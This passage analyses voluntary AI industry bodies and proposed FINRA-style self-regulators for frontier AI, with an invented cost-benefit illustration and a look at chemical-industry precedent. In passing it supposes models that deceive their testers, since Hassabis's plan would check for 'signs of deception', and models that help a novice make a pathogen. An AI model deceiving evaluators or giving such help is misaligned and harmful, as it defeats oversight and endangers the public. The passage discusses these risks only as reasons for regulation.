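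Other critics go further and doubt that self-regulation can work at all. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called big tech's attempts at self-regulation "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, argued that it necessarily creates conflicts of interest, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. If they are right, stricter entry requirements would not fix a body that its members control. Wheeler's narrower criticism, that some bodies are too weak, is easier to defend.

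The same complaint can apply to legislation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warns against a federal law that would require basic disclosures and stop states from requiring more. It thinks such a law could "legitimize the AI industry's behavior" and be as harmful as having no regulation. A weak law may make weak practice look even more acceptable than a weak industry body does, since a company that obeys the law can call itself compliant.

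### Outsiders see the membership, not the practice

Anyone can easily check whether a company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. But an outsider would need test results, internal messages and probably candid employees to find out whether a member followed its own safety framework before its last release. Most people therefore judge companies by what they can see, such as membership, which makes careless members look much like careful ones.

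Press coverage of the FMF's launch in 2023 shows how open the FMF's role was to interpretation. Marketplace (2023) described it as the companies' "own regulatory body", but noted that it had no concrete targets for judging its success. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI and Google Form New Group to Self-Regulate Their AI*, called it "mostly symbolic" because no government could enforce its rules with fines or prosecutions. A listener who heard only the words "regulatory body" would have thought the companies had accepted far more regulation than they had.

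Specialists can make the same mistake. In an online discussion about AI safety, one writer urged readers to support the FMF. A commenter replied that some industry groups are powerful and independent while others are a cheap way to get good publicity, and that a body's existence on paper does little to show which kind it is. The commenter asked how many full-time employees the FMF had, who they answered to, what its budget was, who sat on its board and what its workshops had achieved. The writer, who had relied mostly on the FMF's own announcements, conceded the point. Neither accused the FMF of wrongdoing, and the commenter hoped it was excellent. But a well-informed person had recommended it without knowing how, if at all, the members' agreement to share information would be enforced.

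The FMF's tax return and annual report give details of its budget and board, but they don't show whether any member tests its models properly.

Outside testing would reduce the problem if the results led to action. Miranda Bogen, director of the governance lab at the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that third-party testers alone can't change what companies do. She would also want measurement standards, a way to notify the relevant outsiders when a model fails, mandatory repairs, and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, she warned, evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise". A body that required audits but kept the results private would let its members make an even more impressive claim, while outsiders would know hardly any more than before.

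Membership in a weak industry body probably helps a company most with people who have little time to check its practices. A bank that wants to buy an AI system may have a security team that asks for documents and rejects vague answers. A legislator with twenty minutes for AI this week is much more likely to rely on the body's list of members.

### Why careless companies may be keener to join

Suppose a careful lab and a careless one are considering joining a body that requires only dues and a statement of principles. Membership adds little to the careful lab's reputation, which is already good, but the careless lab benefits much more and doesn't have to change anything. Such a body tends to attract firms with weak safety practices, because they have the most to gain from its name. Economists call this adverse selection. The problem can get worse over time, because as careless firms join,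 membership becomes less impressive and careful firms have less reason to stay.

A body can prevent this by setting a requirement that is harder for a careless lab to meet than for a careful one. Publishing a safety framework is a poor requirement, because a competent policy team can write a good one in a few weeks regardless of what the rest of the company does. Requiring labs to give an independent auditor access to their test records would work better. A lab that ran the tests needs only some staff time to comply, while a lab that skipped them has to run them now or explain why it didn't. A good policy team could satisfy most of the Frontier Model Forum's entry requirements, though evidence of review processes may be harder to fake.

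The FMF shows little sign of adverse selection so far. Careless companies have not rushed to apply, at least publicly, but with only six members a trend would be hard to spot. Older industry bodies had many more members, and researchers have used their records to test whether dirtier or more dangerous firms were more likely to join.

### Rules that the least willing member will accept

Many bodies write their rules by consensus. If five members of a body would accept a minimum of twelve weeks' testing before each release but the sixth would accept only two, a rule that everyone must agree to will require two weeks. The sixth member's reluctance will then have set the industry's standard, and all six can announce that they meet it.

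The low rule can also affect the other five. Before the body existed, a safety team that wanted twelve weeks had to argue only about what the model needed. Now a manager in a hurry can reply that the industry standard is two. The rule was meant to be a minimum, but it has made weak practice look acceptable, and even a careful lab may move towards that minimum when a rival is about to launch.

Majority voting would help only if the outvoted company stayed. A member of a voluntary body can leave, and if the others need it to stay, its threat to leave works much like a veto. They often will need it, since two careful labs gain little from a shared delay if a third rushes. Consensus also has an advantage, because companies are more likely to follow a rule that their own engineers helped write and consider workable.

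The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash developed a theory that explains the choice a body faces here. They studied voluntary environmental programmes and treated each one as a club. Members pay for measures that benefit everyone, such as installing equipment that makes the air cleaner. In return they share in the club's good name, which the club can deny to non-members. One member's use of the name doesn't reduce its value to the others, but a member that behaves badly can damage it for all of them.

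Such a club can fail because too few firms join or because its members shirk. A stricter standard makes the club's name more valuable but membership more burdensome, so fewer firms can justify joining. Either a strict or a lax standard can be the better choice. A lax club with a hundred members may produce more safety work in total than a strict club with three, if its members do the little it asks.

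Potoski and Prakash treated shirking as a separate problem, since a club can have a demanding standard on paper and no way to tell who meets it. They looked for third-party audits, publication of the results, and sanctions. Even the programmes they classified as weak have audits. The FMF's published membership rules contain none of the three, so on this theory its main weakness is a lack of checking, which a stricter written standard would do little to fix.

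A body's guidance may also lack thresholds for innocent reasons. Nobody knows precisely how much help with a pathogen is too much, and honest experts who can't agree on a number will publish a method instead. Outsiders will find it hard to tell that guidance from a draft in which one company removed every number.

### Choosing the easiest body

When several bodies exist, a company can look for the one with the weakest requirements. Economists call this forum shopping, and the standard model of it is about technology rather than safety. In *A Model of Forum Shopping*, Lerner and Tirole (2006) considered the owner of an idea, such as a proposed technical standard, who must convince users that it is worth adopting. The owner picks a certifier, which examines the idea before users decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in whether they sympathise more with owners or with users.

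In a simplified version, a user who adopts the idea gains a + b + c, where a is the appeal that everyone can see, b is hidden quality that only the certifier can discover, and c is the value of any concessions by the owner, such as a free licence. A certifier that considers only the users will approve the idea if a + b + c is at least zero. A certifier friendlier to the owner also gives some weight, w, to the owner's profit, P, and approves if a + b + c + wP is at least zero. It will therefore approve some ideas that leave users worse off.

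The users know w but can't see b. They realise that a friendlier certifier approves more bad ideas, so they adopt an approved idea only if the ideas that certifier approves are worth having on average. The owner therefore does best to choose the friendliest certifier whose approval will still persuade users. If a is high, users need little persuading, and the owner can choose a very friendly certifier and concede almost nothing, but if a is low, the owner has to accept a tougher certifier or concede more.

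In AI safety, the owner is the lab, the certifier is the industry body, the concessions are the lab's safety work, and the users are the customers, journalists and officials whom the lab wants to reassure. On this reading, a famous lab that people already trust can choose a lenient body, while an obscure lab has to do more to earn the same trust. Lerner and Tirole also found that an owner with a limited choice of certifiers must concede more than she would like. This supports the critics who oppose adding bodies, since each new one widens the choice.

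Lerner, Tirole and Benjamin Chiao tested some of these predictions on the procedures of real standard-setting organisations in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*. They found that organisations friendlier to owners did demand fewer concessions, but also that better standards tended to go to friendlier organisations. This should make critics a little careful, since members of a lenient body may have chosen it because they had less to prove. A lenient rulebook is good evidence about the body but much weaker evidence about any one company in it.

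Lerner and Tirole's model only partly supports the critics. In some cases, they found that regulation could not improve on private choices, and partial regulation could make matters worse. But users in their model, unlike the public, know how friendly each certifier is and bear the consequences of adopting a bad idea, so they have good reason to be careful. If an AI model helps someone release a pathogen, most of the victims will never have bought anything from its developer. A customer could reasonably decide that a lab's membership of a lenient body is enough reassurance to use its office assistant, but the rest of the world would still bear the larger risk.

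Labs can also forum-shop among outside inspectors, whom many critics of industry bodies prefer. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would license independent verification organisations to judge whether labs' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. An August article in Fortune (2026) praised the bill for creating a market in verification that would stop companies from "grading their own homework". But if each lab can choose and pay its own verifier, a verifier with a reputation for failing models may struggle to find clients. The licensing rules would have to prevent this, for instance by letting the licensing authority assign verifiers to labs or withdraw the licence of a verifier that passes every lab. SAFA's plan to certify outside auditors has the same problem.

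### An illustration with two bodies

The following numbers are invented and share a single unit of value. They describe one lax lab that will do safety work only if it gains by doing so. The lab gains value from a body's name and loses value by meeting the body's requirements. A second membership adds nothing to its reputation, so it joins at most one body, whichever leaves it better off.

At first there is only a strict body. Membership is worth 10 to the lab, and meeting the requirements costs 8. The lab joins, gains 2, and does safety work costing 8 that it would not otherwise have done. Then an easier body opens. Meeting its requirements costs only 1, and membership is worth 6 because it impresses outsiders slightly less. The lab would gain 5 there instead of 2, so it moves, and its spending on safety work falls from 8 to 1.

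Now suppose that outsiders can tell the two bodies apart, and the easier body's name is worth only 1. The lab gains nothing by joining the easier body, so it returns to the strict one and again does work worth 8.

The easier body can also lead a lab to do more safety work. Suppose the strict body requires work that costs the lab 12, and its name is still worth 10 to the lab. The lab would lose 2 by joining, so it stays out and does no safety work. If the easier body requires work that costs 3 and its name is worth 5, the lab gains 2 by joining, and its safety work rises from 0 to 3.

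| Situation | Gain from strict body | Gain from easier body | Lab's choice | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict body alone, cost 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 | – | Strict body | 8 |
| Easier body opens and impresses outsiders | 10 − 8 = 2 | 6 − 1 = 5 | Easier body | 1 |
| Outsiders can tell the bodies apart | 10 − 8 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Strict body | 8 |
| Strict body alone, cost 12 | 10 − 12 = −2 | – | Neither | 0 |
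| Easier body opens, cost 3 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 5 − 3 = 2 | Easier body | 3 |

People who disagree about a new body often disagree about which of these rows describes the world. Much of the dispute is about whether the lax lab would have met the strict standard and whether outsiders can tell the bodies apart. The body with the easier standard does harm if the lab would have met the strict one and outsiders can't tell the difference. If the lab would never have met the strict standard, the easier body gets a company that was doing no safety work to do some.

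Outsiders don't need perfect judgement to send the lab back to the strict body. When the strict body costs 8, the lab gains 2 by joining it, so the easier body attracts the lab only if its name is worth more than 3. Outsiders who value that name at 6 would have to cut their valuation to below 3. A published comparison of what each body requires and checks might be enough, and it would cost far less than auditing every lab.

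Outsiders could also be too dismissive. In the last row, the lab will join the easier body only if that body's name is worth more than 3. If journalists treated every modest body as a fraud, a company that did a little would get no more credit than one that did nothing. An accurate label, such as "publishes a safety policy, not audited", would suit this case better than a grand title or contempt.

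The first question is hard to answer for AI labs, because no existing industry body combines a demanding standard with checks and penalties. Even the FMF is closer to the easier body in the example than to the strict one. Critics who say that a weak body displaces a strict one are therefore usually thinking of a strict body that doesn't exist yet, or a law that legislators might otherwise pass. The Open Secure AI Alliance asks much less of its members than the FMF does. Several developers from outside the FMF have joined it, and Amazon and Microsoft have joined without leaving the FMF. This looks a little more like the bottom row than the second, but the Alliance is only a few months old and mostly works on a different problem.

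The example also counts only the lax lab's safety work and assumes that nobody else acts differently. If legislators become less concerned because the lab has joined an industry body, the lab's safety work could rise from 0 to 3 while a rule that would have required 12 from everyone is never passed.

### Can a low first step lead to a higher one?

Supporters of modest bodies reply that such bodies have to start somewhere. Even Harrison Dupré, who thought the FMF mostly symbolic, granted that it was a start. CEPA, a think tank, suggested that the FMF and the labs' voluntary commitments could develop into a standards and enforcement body like the one for the electricity grid. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded body under federal oversight that begins with voluntary pre-release reviews, which could later become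 mandatory rules for market access.

The FMF's history gives this reply some support, since its entry requirements are stricter now than in 2023. But the changes mostly concern what companies must put in writing, and after more than three years the published rules still include no audits or penalties.

The example suggests why the later steps are harder. The easier body in the bottom row requires 3 units of work and has a name worth 5. It can raise its requirements to 4 and the lab will stay, because it still gains 1. If it raises them to 6, the lab will leave unless the name has become worth more than 6. A stricter body may well earn a better name, but only once outsiders notice the change, and its members have to do the extra work straight away.

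A government or large customers could make membership worth more. Suppose that only members may sell to public agencies, and that this access is worth 10 to the lab, raising the value of membership to 15. The body could then ask for work costing nearly that much without losing the lab. Hassabis's market-access rules would work this way, as does the threat of blacklisting in Wheeler's money-laundering example.

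Someone also has to decide to raise the requirements. If the members decide by consensus, a company that kept the first requirement low can keep the next one low too. A body could avoid this by setting a timetable when it is founded, for example requiring independent audits from the second year and published results from the third. Companies may accept a future obligation more readily than an immediate one, particularly before they know which of them it will hurt most. Alternatively, the members could give the decision to people they don't appoint and can't dismiss.

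Without some such arrangement, a body can stay at its first step for years. *Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* warns that an initiative led by Anthropic could "plateau" as something that looks credible on paper but doesn't constrain anyone. A former participant in the FMF's work had a related doubt about SAFA, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

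SAFA's planners seem to want it to do more than give advice. As Stan reported, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. The three labs first wanted a body with federal oversight, and dropped the idea only after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. But they have not yet said what SAFA could do to a company that breaks its rules. If they launch it without penalties and promise to add them later, the companies that would face the penalties will probably be the ones voting on them.

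## The case for a self-regulator under public supervision

Some people want AI companies to write their own safety rules through a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) that answers to a public agency. The most detailed plan is in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Membership of the SRO would be compulsory, the industry would fund it, and the supervising agency could direct it or veto its decisions. Congress already uses SROs for stockbroking, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

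Supporters want to combine the companies' knowledge with the government's power to compel. Companies understand their models and can revise a technical rule quickly, but a voluntary body tends to adopt only the rules its least willing member will accept. A government can force that member to comply, but it has trouble hiring people who can tell whether a rule makes sense. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. He concedes that Congress could in theory let an ordinary regulator pay such salaries, charge the industry for them and skip the slower rule-making procedures. But he argues that Congress has never done this for a regulator and has done it repeatedly for self-regulatory organisations (SROs). His case therefore depends partly on Congress continuing to act this way, and someone who thinks a serious AI accident would change that could reasonably prefer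 a public agency.

### How FINRA works

Most of the plans copy FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA had nearly 3,400 active member firms in early 2024, and its members fund it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* counts this as an advantage, since an AI body funded the same way would not depend on Congress for money every year. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. This rule is much stricter than the test of independence on the Frontier Model Forum's tax return, which an executive of a member company can pass.

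FINRA can draft a rule but can't bring it into force without the SEC. Rule 4111, for example, lets FINRA label a brokerage with a history of misconduct "restricted" and make it set money aside. FINRA filed the proposal on 16 November 2020, and the SEC (2020) invited public comments. FINRA amended the proposal twice, the SEC approved it in July 2021, and FINRA began evaluating firms under it in 2022. The SEC can also add to a self-regulator's rules or delete parts of them, though Thomas notes that it rarely does.

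FINRA then applies the rule itself. FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Reid & Rudiger LLC* (2026), a ruling on a small brokerage with about 300 customers, sets out the steps:

1. FINRA counts warning signs at every member as of 1 June each year, in six categories. They include customer complaints that led to an arbitration award or a settlement of at least $15,000, pending disciplinary cases, and brokers who came from an expelled firm.
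2. It divides each count by the number of people registered with the firm. Reid & Rudiger had ten people and three such complaints, so it scored 0.30, and the threshold for a firm of its size was 0.20. Four pending cases gave it 0.40 against a threshold of 0.10. A firm must reach two thresholds, and pending cases alone are not enough.
3. Staff check whether the events really suggest a high risk to investors.
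4. A firm that reaches the thresholds for the first time may dismiss staff to get back below them. Reid & Rudiger chose not to.
5. FINRA calculates a deposit, $133,000 in this case, and meets the firm to hear its objections. It aims for a sum that will change the firm's behaviour without putting it out of business.
6. If FINRA still restricts the firm, the firm can ask for a hearing.

The hearing officers are FINRA employees, but they take no part in investigations. According to FINRA's *Office of Hearing Officers*, only the chief executive can dismiss them, and they can appeal a dismissal. They sometimes overrule the staff. One officer approved the restriction on Reid & Rudiger in June 2026, but two weeks later, in FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Spartan Capital Securities, LLC* (2026), another ordered reconsideration of a decision that included a $1,851,000 deposit.

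FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm for worse conduct. FINRA (2025) reports the expulsion of Alpine Securities for charging customers an unfair $5,000 monthly fee and misusing their assets. Alpine appealed to FINRA's appeals council, which upheld the expulsion but cut the repayment to customers from $2.3 million to about $803,000, according to Shumaker's *FINRA Issues Administrative Order and Decision Regarding Alpine Sanctions*. Alpine then appealed to the SEC, and a firm that loses there can go to a federal court. Since June 2025, FINRA has generally had to delay an expulsion while the SEC reviews it, according to PolicyRisk's *FINRA Pauses Broker Expulsions for SEC's Thorough Review Process*, but it can restrict the firm in the meantime.

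### How strict FINRA has been

FINRA formally has nearly all the powers that the Frontier Model Forum lacks, but its critics think it uses them too gently. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said its fines were so low that some larger brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. If he is right, even compulsory membership and real penalties do not guarantee that breaking a rule costs a firm more than it gains.

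According to Kahn, SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA gave no firm the "restricted" label in the first year, although at least 13 brokerages appeared to qualify. Rozen (2024) had reported on a search that SLCG made of FINRA's public database nine months after FINRA began publishing the label. FINRA replied that the evaluation process "is ongoing" and declined to say whether it had restricted anyone. SLCG isn't neutral, since it often supplies expert witnesses to investors in lawsuits, but lawyers for the brokerages had not heard of a restricted firm either.

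FINRA has a partial defence. Its *Regulatory Notice 21-34* describes a multi-step process that narrows the rule to the firms of most concern. In the Spartan case, a FINRA official testified that reaching the thresholds does not automatically make a firm restricted. SLCG worked from public records, so some of its 13 firms may have avoided restriction for good reasons that those records don't show.

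Other firms escaped the label by dismissing brokers. A single broker accounted for two of Reid & Rudiger's three complaints. Without him, the firm would have had one complaint among nine people, or about 0.11 per person, and would probably have avoided the label. The rule would then have pushed out a broker with a poor record, which FINRA could call a success, but he could have looked for a job elsewhere, and the managers responsible for him would have stayed. The Wall Street Journal once found more than 5,000 brokers from expelled firms still in business.

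The label can harm a firm. According to a letter from FINRA to the SEC, the brokerage Cetera objected to publishing the label because the stigma would make a firm more likely to fail. FINRA was using the label by 2026, but slowly. It began investigating sales practices at Reid & Rudiger in 2020 and restricted the firm in February 2026. The firm stopped trading in April, two months before the hearing officer approved the restriction. The deposit was also only about 2% of the $6.1 million that customers were claiming in pending cases, although customers often settle for much less than they claim. An AI developer can release several generations of models in six years, so a self-regulator for AI would have to work much faster.

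FINRA's treatment of large firms matters more for an AI self-regulator, where nearly every member would be large. Financial Planning's *In FINRA's new crosshairs?* concluded from FINRA's analysis that only small and mid-sized brokerages were likely to get the label. The complaint threshold is lower for the biggest firms, at 0.10 per person, but a firm with 10,000 brokers would still need 1,000 successful complaints in five years to reach it.

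### The proposals of 2026

By the summer of 2026, the labs had a practical reason to want a self-regulatory organisation. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to a new model at the government's request before releasing it (Claims Journal, 2026). Both companies thought the government had gone too far. With published tests, they would at least have known in advance what their models had to pass.

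Several plans followed within weeks. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a body called a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a more ambitious plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which would eventually require models to pass a test before release. Days later, the press reported on a draft plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. On 10 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already called for the government to hold the regulatory power itself.

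| Proposal | Who supervises | Check before release | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Possibly the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department | The developer states that it followed its own safety framework; audits against technical standards come later | Not spelled out |
| Hassabis | The federal government, with no agency named | Voluntary review at first, a compulsory test later | The standards body, once the test is compulsory |
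| Bessent draft | The SEC | Undecided in July | Undecided in July |
| Amodei | The government regulates directly | Compulsory third-party audit | The government |
| Thomas | A new agency in the Commerce Department | Compulsory tests, including for models that a lab uses only internally | The SRO before deployment, the agency afterwards |

Google proposes starting with audits of procedure. Each developer would publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed that framework. Google lists what a framework must contain, but each developer would choose its own risk thresholds, so one with a lax framework could pass by following it. The auditors would also work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, in which developers describe their own models. The developer could respond to the findings before the report became final. Only the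 FARO would receive the report, so customers and journalists would know little more than that an audit had happened.

Google compares the FARO to bodies with binding rules, yet its president of global affairs described the audits as "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). Tech Policy Press objected more broadly that Google was helping to decide what counts as an AI problem by reserving the new regulator for national-security dangers and leaving most other uses of AI to existing law.

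Hassabis would have the body test the models themselves. It would decide which benchmark scores make a model "frontier-class", then test those models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology and for signs of deception. The labs would help design the first tests, but later the body would build its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. At first, labs would voluntarily share a model "up to 30 days before release". Kahn describes this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum, so a lab that handed over its model three days before launch would still comply.

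Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs, which Google's FARO plan does not mention. This is close to what Pacing the Frontier asked for. He does not explain who would order the slowdown or what would happen to a lab that refused. He told Axios in an interview (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*) that he wanted most board members to be independent and the body to be running before the end of the year.

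Bessent came to the subject through warnings from financial institutions that advanced models could expose critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment system (Mueller 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*). His draft would give both Wall Street and the AI industry a part in setting standards. This could make the standards stricter on hacking, since banks are likely victims, but banks have much less reason to care about pathogens. In July, President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and officials had not settled the tests, the funding or the SEC's exact role. The plan later stalled, and the labs turned to SAFA.

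Amodei wants compulsory third-party audits and a government that can stop a dangerous model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (2026). He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, stops unsafe aeroplanes from taking off. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also includes "government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments". But under OpenAI's June plan, the evaluator cannot block a release, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

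Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opens with the complaint that political institutions are far too slow for AI. Thomas makes the same complaint and concludes that the industry should draft the rules.

Suppose tests suggest, but don't prove, that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen. In an FAA-style system, a government official with no stake in the launch would decide whether to release it. In a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), staff who answer to a board with industry members would decide first, and the supervising agency would hear any appeal. The SRO's staff might understand the tests better, but the official would be further from the developer's commercial interests. FINRA's record offers limited guidance here because its restricted label depends mostly on past complaints and disciplinary cases, and a regulator that waited for complaints about a pathogen would act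 too late.

### Thomas's design

Thomas complains that the other plans leave out how the body would enforce its rules. He also tries to prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, by not letting the industry make certain decisions. Capture can make rules too lenient, but it can also produce rules that burden newcomers and protect established companies. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei rejects the idea that people must choose between regulation that ends in capture and the wide distribution of AI, including open models.

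Any organisation with a model trained on at least 10^26 floating-point operations would have to join the self-regulatory organisation (SRO). Only a handful of models now pass that threshold. The scale of training is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, so Thomas would eventually replace the threshold with a test of capability. The supervisor would update the threshold and could also designate as a member any company that had plainly arranged its business to avoid the rules. Thomas gives the supervisor these powers because existing members could otherwise set the membership criteria to suit themselves. Google would let either the SRO or the government's standards institute write the capability test.

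Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. The member companies would elect the industry governors, instead of each appointing one as at the Frontier Model Forum, so that no company was guaranteed a seat it could use to push rules that mainly helped itself. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

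A candidate for an independent seat would need a majority of both the industry governors and the independent ones, because Thomas wants people whom both sides respect. But if the industry had five seats, three company representatives could block any candidate, including a well-qualified critic. The supervisor could veto a candidate but could not appoint one whom the governors had rejected. This seems the weakest part of his defence against capture. Over several years, the companies could fill the independent seats with people who had never given them trouble.

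The supervisor would have to approve the SRO's rules. It could also demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write its own if the SRO failed to respond adequately. Thomas's proposal combines two existing powers. The agency that oversees the electricity grid can order its SRO to propose a standard but has no good remedy for a poor response, whereas the SEC can rewrite an SRO's rules. Thomas expects an SRO without such pressure to write one set of rules to satisfy the law and then stop.

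This changes the bargaining in the earlier example, where five companies would accept twelve weeks of testing and one would accept only two. The reluctant company can no longer leave, because membership is compulsory. If all six delay, the supervisor can set a deadline. Companies that expect it to impose sixteen weeks have good reason to propose twelve. But if they expect it to accept two, the threat of intervention gives them no reason to propose more, and much of the benefit of Thomas's design is lost.

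Enforcement staff, separate from the people who design the tests, would audit a developer's work from the choice of training data to the monitoring of released models. A lab would have to test even models it kept for its own researchers, so the rules would cover the automated research that worries many lab employees. The self-regulator would try to settle most disputes by getting the developer to fix the problem. It could also order extra tests or closer monitoring, but the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions of released models. A developer could appeal to the self-regulator's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

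Thomas argues that the SRO would have several reasons to enforce its rules. Companies want someone to check their rivals, and each rule burdens some companies more than others, so some member will usually gain from its enforcement. Under his proposal, the supervisor could also punish the SRO for neglecting its duties or act against a developer directly.

Each developer would also name safety officers, who would sit on a committee with direct access to the board. The SRO could require any officer who signs off a safety evaluation to hold an SRO licence. Officers would then be personally accountable for any false statement they signed, and could take their licence to another employer if they refused to sign. They would still depend on their companies for pay and promotion, so the licence would help most if rival labs were willing to hire someone who had delayed a launch.

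Thomas proposes funding the self-regulator through a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The levy would cover foreign and open-weight models running on American machines, and no single developer could threaten to withhold its fees. Congress would set upper and lower limits on the levy as a share of spending on computing. For example, a levy of 0.1% on $100 billion of spending would raise $100 million, enough for 100 engineers at Thomas's figure of $1 million each. Some of the money would still come from AI developers, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and also develop models.

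### Independence, access and compulsory rules

Some critics don't think a well-designed board can keep industry money from shaping safety standards. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare labs that fund their own evaluators to securities issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's majority of public governors only partly reassures them. They cite concerns about "composition drift", in which public representatives' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities.

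Nguyen and colleagues would instead divide the work, with only money from outside the industry paying for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. The labs would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. This separates the labs from rule-making more cleanly than Thomas's proposal, which would have companies lend staff to the committees that draft the rules. But Nguyen and colleagues don't identify who would supply the outside money, and the people best able to write the standards mostly work for the labs.

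Access to models may matter as much as funding. Evaluators now see a model only if its developer agrees, usually under a confidentiality agreement and for one release at a time. A developer may refuse the next model to an evaluator who publishes an awkward result. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement covering several years of both funding and access, including access to unreleased systems, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. A statute could go further by giving inspectors a right of entry, which Thomas's compulsory audits would require.

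They also warn that the science of testing is immature, and suggest that a new body should certify processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on a particular day. This gives some support to Google's plan to begin with procedural audits, but it does not justify leaving the move to stricter rules open-ended. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who runs the AI safety non-profit LawZero, told Kahn's readers that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary standards, but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies met the standards.

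Hassabis's essay proposes making the tests compulsory once they are "effective and robust", but it sets no date and does not specify who would judge this. Since the labs would help to design the first tests, they could keep finding reasons why the tests were not ready. A better roadmap would set a date and require the supervisor to explain any delay publicly.

Thomas thinks only Congress can create a full self-regulatory organisation, which would need compulsory membership and an exemption from competition law. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, would approve the group's testing guidelines, and federal agencies could buy only from companies that followed them. A developer could still refuse to join,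 but it would risk losing government contracts.

CAISI would later become the core of the permanent supervisor. Its recent history shows why Thomas worries about political control as well as capture by companies. Its director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and the administration had earlier replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas relies on the SRO's board, which the president could not dismiss, for some independence.

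The Constitution may limit how much independence the board can have. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional, which would be a serious problem for any regulator modelled on it. Brokers have raised constitutional objections too. A FINRA hearing officer rejected one in May 2026, but the officer is a FINRA employee, so the ruling is unlikely to settle the question. Courts restrict the power that government can hand to private bodies, so Thomas tries to meet the objection by requiring the supervisor to approve every rule and letting it enforce the rules directly. But the more decisions the courts require the supervisor to make, the more influence the president gains over the SRO, which weakens Thomas's case for preferring it to an ordinary agency.

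## What happened when other industries regulated themselves

Industry bodies for AI are too new to have much of a record, but other industries have regulated themselves for decades. The best evidence on whether joining an industry body changes what a company does comes from American chemical makers. Since 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected reports from factories on the toxic chemicals they release, whether or not their owners are members. Researchers can therefore compare members with non-members, which nobody can yet do for AI labs.

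### Responsible Care without outside checks

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and much of the public blamed the whole industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Every member had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

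King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes set no limit on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and had its chief executive sign the result. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

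King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. By the end, 160 of the firms were members, and they owned roughly a third of the facilities. Because some chemicals are more dangerous than others, King and Lenox weighted each pound released by how small a spill of that chemical triggers an emergency. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

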